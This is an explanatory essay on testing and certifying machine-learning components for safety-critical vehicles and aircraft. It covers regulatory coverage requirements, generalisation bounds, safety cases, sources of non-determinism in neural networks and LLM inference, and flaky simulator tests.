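The demands for complete and representative data can conflict. One suggested completeness check compresses the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot, which the points should fill evenly. If 90% of real encounters happen in clear weather, a representative data set will probably form a dense cluster there and fail the check. Thinning out the cluster, a remedy EASA suggests, makes the data less representative. Stratified sampling can reconcile the two demands, provided the applicant weights the results afterwards.

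For safety-related uses, the test data must not share any data point with the training data. Applicants should apply this rule to near-duplicates as well. Two successive frames from the same landing are different data points, but they are so similar that testing a network on one after training it on the other reveals little about how it handles new data.

EASA warns that if poor test results lead to changes in the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new, independent one. An applicant who wants to bound the failure probability below 1% in all 81 classes at once could need another 59,616 images for each attempt.

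### All pairs or every combination

EASA expects applicants to evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" before testing can be considered complete, both for the trained model and for the component on its final hardware. This most naturally means 100% two-way coverage, which the obstacle detector's nine-test array achieves. However, the applicant chooses how to divide each parameter into ranges. If the developers merged rain and fog into "bad weather", the tests could cover every pair without including any images of fog. The objective also sets no minimum number of tests per pair.

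Another, stricter objective requires test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not define that level. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as at least one test in every combination that could matter. Their collision-avoidance example has 100 ranges of height difference and 60 of time, so covering every pair of ranges would take at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 tests. Covering every combination would take 192,000 tests, or 76,416 after they remove the combinations they consider impossible or harmless.

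They then measured the coverage of 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%), with about 300 rows for each combination covered. More than two-thirds of the covered combinations were ones the researchers had ruled out. Of the 76,416 they had not ruled out, the data covered 2,001 (2.6%). The simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can still leave most combinations uncovered.

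Stefani and colleagues argue that engineers have no standard method for demonstrating the completeness EASA wants. They also criticise an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, which checked for gaps in a small example by looking at a plot and did not specify how fine the divisions should be.

Stefani and colleagues' criterion is open to Wiesbrock's objection that coverage ignores how often situations occur. They would let applicants leave out very unlikely combinations, but only if the authority agrees. Requiring that agreement is sensible because "very unlikely" is often a guess, and an applicant has an incentive to guess low.

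### A guarantee for unseen data

EASA also expects a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error rate measured in development and the one in operation. The applicant has to show that the gap is smaller than some value ε with probability at least 1 − δ. One classical bound is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of this type can label in every possible way.

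This bound is too loose to be useful for large networks. With d = 1 million and 1 million training examples, the gap could be as large as 83 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that the bound's values are often too large, and suggests a bound based on a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

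Even this bound is coarse for safety purposes, since a component with a measured error rate of 0.1% could have a true rate of 1.1%. It also holds only if the test images are a representative sample. EASA therefore has separate objectives for difficult conditions, under which applicants should test edge cases inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, as well as inputs unlike the training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

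The guidance sets no general pass mark for these tests. Applicants define the acceptable levels for most measures. The component's safety requirements come from the assessment of the whole system.

### Defence testing in the United States

The US Department of Defense buys the systems it tests, so its rules bind its own testers and programme managers. DoD (2024) set them out in Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9 of that year. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

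Testers have to define the operational space and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. The manual names combinatorial testing as one suitable technique but sets no coverage percentage, so testers define their own criteria for adequate testing. One suggested criterion is whether the data contain the combinations of features that occur in the operating environment. This is close to set-difference coverage, but it compares the data with the real world instead of with another data set.

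The manual adds a fourth, independent data set to the usual three for training, validation and testing. Developers see the ordinary test set but never the independent one, so they cannot tune the model to it. The independent set must represent real operations and include new kinds of examples, to show whether the system copes with changing conditions. This makes the test demanding, but the share of examples the system fails is not its failure rate in operation.

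The manual's rules on access depart most from past practice, given the refusals that Porter and colleagues reported. Programme managers must ensure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers also help shape contracts so that these provide access to the trained weights and the developer's computing environment. The office that issued the manual can still approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees.

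When a civil manufacturer buys a ready-made model, EASA lets it rely on the supplier's documents for much of the evidence about training. If the documents are insufficient, the manufacturer must meet the training objectives itself. In either case, it needs its own test data.

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving testers early enough to influence the requirements and the design. It also describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible for many AI components".

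This is compatible with EASA's demand for coverage of the whole ODD, because the two agencies mean different things. An applicant can put a test in every box if the boxes are large enough. The defence department is concerned with whether the result of one test provides any evidence about the rest of its box.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in sun glare. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the known hazardous scenarios directly and look for unknown ones by other means, such as long drives on real roads.

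Developers also set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate, and derive a validation target from it, such as the number of hours the vehicle must drive without a crash. The standard prescribes neither number. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for both the data and the component and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

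A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles suggests, in a footnote, an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate takes 30 million hours without a death, or about four months for 10,000 vehicles running day and night. That is feasible for a large fleet already in service, but not for a prototype.

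The UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets figures for particular abilities, such as the 150-metre detection range mentioned earlier, but no overall failure rate. UN guidelines from 2024 cover automated driving more broadly. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. Governments have since worked on turning them into binding regulations.

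### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A very short one for the obstacle detector might look like this:

```
The vehicle is acceptably safe in its ODD.
  1. The detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall.
       Evidence: 3,000 random encounters without a miss
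  2. It misses at most 1 in 100 in every class.
       Evidence: 736 passed tests in each of the 81 classes
  3. The vehicle stops safely when it leaves the ODD.
       Evidence: tests of the monitor and the brakes
  4. The four conditions are the ones that matter.
       Evidence: expert review, crash records, logs from the road
```

Statistics support the first claim, and the second needs both coverage and statistics. Neither coverage nor statistics can establish the fourth, because the list of conditions leaves out glare. The case also needs an argument that missing one obstacle in 1,000 is acceptable, which depends on the vehicle's other sensors and on how often obstacles appear.

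UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address, including machine learning and the operational design domain, and requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark.

The documents differ in what an applicant can argue from:

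| Document | Coverage of conditions | Numerical failure target | Basis for acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA guidance | All pairs for performance, whole ODD for test data | Comes from each system's safety assessment | Evidence for each objective |
| DoD manual | Full operational space, by the testers' own criteria | None | Evaluation by government testers |
| ISO 21448 | Known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Set by the developer | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
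| UL 4600 | Justified by the developer | None | Full safety case |

None of these regulators or standards accepts either coverage or a failure-rate estimate as sufficient on its own. EASA comes closest to specifying a coverage level, but it also asks for statistical evidence and uses the measured performance in the system's safety assessment. Only UL 4600 and the UN guidelines explicitly centre the assessment on a full safety case, though an applicant who met all of EASA's objectives would have most of the material for one.

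The flexibility of safety cases is also their main weakness, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. A developer whose detector has passed 59,616 tests could easily make the same assumption about the fourth claim. An assessor can guard against this by asking what evidence would disprove each claim and whether anyone has looked for it.

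## Whether testing can reduce the uncertainty of a non-deterministic system

Tests can support a claim that the obstacle detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, but they cannot show whether it will miss the next one. It is tempting to conclude that testing only measures unpredictability and never reduces it. Whether that is true depends on where the unpredictability comes from:

| Source | Example | What tests do about it |
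| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation between runs on the same input | An image scores 0.49 on one run and 0.51 on the next | Measure it, if testers repeat the runs |
| Chance differences between situations in one class | One pedestrian in the fog wears a grey coat and another carries a torch | Measure the average effect |
| Sharp sensitivity to details that no class records | A tiny turn of the camera changes a detection into a miss | Measure how often it causes failures, but miss most of the details responsible |
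| Conditions nobody listed | Sun glare | Miss them, if the tests come from the list |
| Change after testing | Retraining, a scratched lens or a new type of scooter | Miss it until someone tests again |

Tests alone remove none of these, but engineers can use the results to remove some. Random encounters from real driving cover unlisted conditions better than the table suggests, because they include a condition such as glare as often as it occurs, even if nobody thought to list it. But even a large sample can miss a rare condition.

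A failure rate measured in ordinary driving also no longer applies if someone deliberately alters an image to fool the network. For example, AlexNet labelled a school bus an ostrich after the image had been altered in this way.

### The next foggy night

Suppose that the designers allow driving in fog at night, and that the detector misses a pedestrian on 1% of foggy nights, with one encounter per night. A tester runs 10,000 representative tests and sees 100 misses. The typical chance error in the measured rate is

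√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is 1% plus or minus 0.2 points. After only 100 tests it would have been about ten times as wide. The next foggy night, however, is as uncertain as before, with a 1% chance of a miss.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let Y be 1 if the detector fails on the next foggy night and 0 if it does not, and let p be its unknown failure probability. Then

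variance of Y = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average and variance on the right are over the values of p that the tester considers possible. The first term is aleatory and the second epistemic. If the tester initially considers every value of p from 0 to 2% equally likely, the numbers are:

| | Before the tests | After 100 misses in 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance: average of p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
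| Lack of knowledge: variance of p | 0.000033 | 0.000001 |

The tests reduce epistemic uncertainty by a factor of about 33, but for a single night that uncertainty was already tiny, so they barely help a passenger predict whether tonight's journey will go wrong.

The operator of a fleet gains much more from the tests. Over N foggy nights, the chance part of the variance grows in proportion to N, but the epistemic part grows in proportion to N², because an error in p affects every night in the same direction. For 10,000 nights, the operator expects about 100 misses both before and after the tests, but the typical error in that forecast falls from about 59 misses to about 14. Even perfect knowledge of p would leave an error of about 10.

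### Turning chance into knowledge

Testing can also reduce the aleatory part if it leads engineers to a cause. Suppose they look through the 100 misses and notice that 91 happened with oncoming headlights in view, although only one foggy night in ten has any. They can split the class:

| Foggy nights | Share of nights | Tests | Misses | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With oncoming headlights | 10% | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% |
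| Without | 90% | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |

The detector has not changed, and its overall miss rate is still 1%. But the vehicle can detect headlights, so it can slow down or stop for them. Stopping on one foggy night in ten would prevent 91% of the misses.

By the variance formula, the split explains only about 7% of the uncertainty previously attributed to chance, because most nights with headlights still pass without a miss. Further splits could explain more. If the network is deterministic, they could in principle explain all of it, because the exact image determines the output and the apparent chance comes from the tester not knowing the image. In practice, knowing a cause helps only if the vehicle can detect that cause before the miss.

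A supposed cause can also be a coincidence, especially if engineers check many features, so they need to confirm it on fresh tests.

Delta debugging can help find the cause of a failure at the end of a long simulation by automatically removing parts of the test and checking whether the failure still occurs. On a non-deterministic system, a single rerun cannot show whether removing a part made the failure disappear. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically. They tried this on an elevator dispatcher, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because the removed parts had added variation.

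### Why the same input can give different outputs

Some systems use random numbers deliberately. The robot arm in that study turns random noise into movements, guided by its camera images, and the elevator dispatcher uses a randomised search to assign lifts. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the generator produce the same sequence every time.

Arithmetic is a less obvious cause of non-determinism. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum rounds the 0.1 away, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A neural network adds up millions of products, and its software adds them in whatever order is fastest.

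A language model's answer to the same request can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes this to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which affects the order in which numbers are added. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the result never changed.

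Researchers asked a language model the same question 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, repeatable arithmetic increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

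Small rounding differences can add up to large differences in test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models without random choices on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero, though small differences remained on other tests. Fixing the random seed did not prevent the variation, because the seed does not control rounding.

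The number format can also change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats. Recalculating the last step in 32 bits whenever the two best options were close made more of the outputs agree, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. Hardware is another cause of variation. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results usually repeat on a single device, but different generations of GPU can add numbers in different orders. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that repeatable output requires using a single GPU architecture.

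Rounding differences should affect a camera-based detector less than a language model. A language model generates each token from the previous ones, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. A detector that processes each image separately does not carry differences forward this way, and a tiny rounding difference changes its answer only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. In a vehicle, the detector can also use a fixed batch size, which removes one source of rounding differences. Timing may be a bigger problem, because a late frame can change when the brakes come on, and fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

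Engineers also need to test the version that will run in the vehicle. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) points out that repeatability and agreement with an earlier reference version are separate requirements. A converted detector could give the same answer every time on the vehicle's chip and still differ from the detector that passed its tests in the laboratory.

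### Flaky tests in driving simulators

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The table gives the figure for the flakiest requirement in each set-up.

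| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Share that both passed and failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane-keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |

Amini and colleagues conclude that the modular system was much less flaky than the end-to-end one. This is true for lane-keeping (1% against 40%), but for distance to other vehicles the modular system was flakier (6% against 4%).

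Running each Pylot test ten times revealed 66 scenarios in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle, compared with 19 when each test ran once. However, this took ten times as many simulations. At the single-run rate, using the same number of simulations to test a new scenario each time would have revealed about 190.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, ran 220 standard scenarios in the CARLA simulator ten times each with a camera-and-lidar driving system. Of these, 96 (43.6%) were flaky, meaning that the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. In one scenario, another car sometimes cut in ahead of the tested vehicle and caused a severe crash, and at other times stayed behind and caused a lighter one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a simpler driving system, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios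 were flaky.

Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. This figure exaggerates the difference because it is the product of the similarities of about 480 successive observations and actions. If each were 99.5% similar, the product would be about 9%. Their more useful finding is that 217 of the 220 scenarios began to differ within the first three observations, so most of the problem probably lies in how the simulator sets up a scenario. Correcting the setup might make many of these tests repeatable.

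Discarding flaky tests is risky. Amini and colleagues watched reruns of 40 of them and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished beneath the car. Most of the others showed unstable steering or ordinary driving that ended differently, so they could point to real faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when the simulators agree. This reduces false alarms but could hide a failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

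### Separating runs from situations

Repeated runs show whether failures come from the scenario or from variation between runs. For example, two detectors, each tested in 100 simulated scenarios with ten runs per scenario, could both fail in 10% of runs. Detector A could fail every run in ten of the scenarios and never fail in the rest, while detector B fails one run in ten in every scenario.

If q is a scenario's own chance of failure on one run and p is the average of q over all scenarios, the earlier formula becomes

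p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The total variance is 0.09 for both detectors. All of A's variance is between scenarios, so engineers should look for what the ten failing scenarios have in common. All of B's is between runs of the same scenario, so they should examine timing, random numbers and the simulator. With only one run per scenario, the two detectors would look the same. Wan and Wang's vision-language models behaved more like A, since about 90% of their joint failures recurred on a second run.

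Ten runs give only a rough estimate of q. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

New scenarios usually improve an estimate of the overall failure rate more than repeated runs do. With 1,000 simulations of detector A, the typical error is 3 percentage points for 100 scenarios run ten times each, but less than 1 point for 1,000 scenarios run once each. For B, the two approaches give the same typical error. A tester can therefore run most scenarios once and repeat a random subset to learn where the variation comes from.

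A simulated test's result includes the simulator's own randomness. Real traffic also varies from one occasion to the next, but there is no reason to expect a simulator's timing errors to vary in the same way.

### Retesting after a change

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on testing for the US Air Force, states that deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. It expects developers to record those conditions, retrain the model, and test the new version under both the old and new conditions.

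Retraining a model on the same data can add variation. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compared repeatable and non-repeatable arithmetic during training and inference. Non-repeatable arithmetic added variation at both stages, but seemed to add more during training.

Running the old and new versions of a detector on the same images makes a retest more informative. If the old version misses 100 obstacles in 10,000 images and the new one misses 80, the change could consist of 50 corrected misses and 30 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 80 changed images would occur only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably better on average. But it also failed on 30 images that the old one handled, and engineers should check whether those failures share a cause. The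 comparison does not replace an independent test set.

Wear and changes in the environment are harder to notice because nobody releases a new version, so engineers have to keep measuring. At a 1% miss rate, 1,000 independent foggy nights produce about 10 misses. If the engineers investigate whenever they count 16 or more, they will have a false alarm about 5% of the time and catch a doubling of the miss rate about 85% of the time. Counting misses requires an oracle for ordinary driving, because there is no crash report when a missed pedestrian steps aside.

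### Whether a bounded failure rate is enough

One view is that learned components are inherently unpredictable, which makes testing inadequate wherever lives depend on them. A failure rate is an average over past situations, and the next situation may be unlike any of them. The National Academies' report on safety-critical machine learning warns that learning algorithms and their theory break down when the distribution of inputs changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications", and that small changes to such systems can have very large effects. It also describes meaningful safety metrics as "nearly impossible to develop for the ML model itself", because the system cannot recognise when it is outside its ODD. An average failure rate per encounter also does not show whether failures can coincide. If a thousand cars use the same weights, one unusual fog bank could cause all of them to fail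 on the same evening.

The opposing view is that safety engineering has never required predicting individual failures. Engineers don't know which tyre will burst next, but they accept a type of tyre because they know roughly how often it fails, and they design the car so that a driver can usually survive a burst. By the same reasoning, a detector with a measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is usable if a radar or a safe fallback covers the misses.

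On this view, variation between runs can sometimes help, and non-determinism is not the main problem. If a detector misses a pedestrian in an image on 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that three runs on that image all miss is 1 in 1,000. A deterministic detector that misses the pedestrian on the first run will also miss on the other two.

I find the second view more convincing about randomness itself, but its comparison with tyres depends on a stable environment. The physics of rubber won't change by next year, but there will be new vehicles, signs and clothing on city streets. The comparison fits better for a detector on a fixed route inside a warehouse.

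The two sides also disagree about how complete the list of conditions has to be. A large random sample from real use reduces the need for a list because it includes common conditions that nobody named. Simulated tests, weighted estimates and many runtime monitors do not cover unnamed conditions in this way, so they depend more on a complete list.

How much these doubts matter depends on the tolerable risk. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that some unlisted condition makes the detector fail in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. That adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure probability. This addition is negligible if the detector may miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 because other safeguards will catch those it misses. If the limit is 1 failure in a billion encounters, the same doubt exceeds it by a factor of 10,000, and no feasible number of passed tests would remove the doubt.
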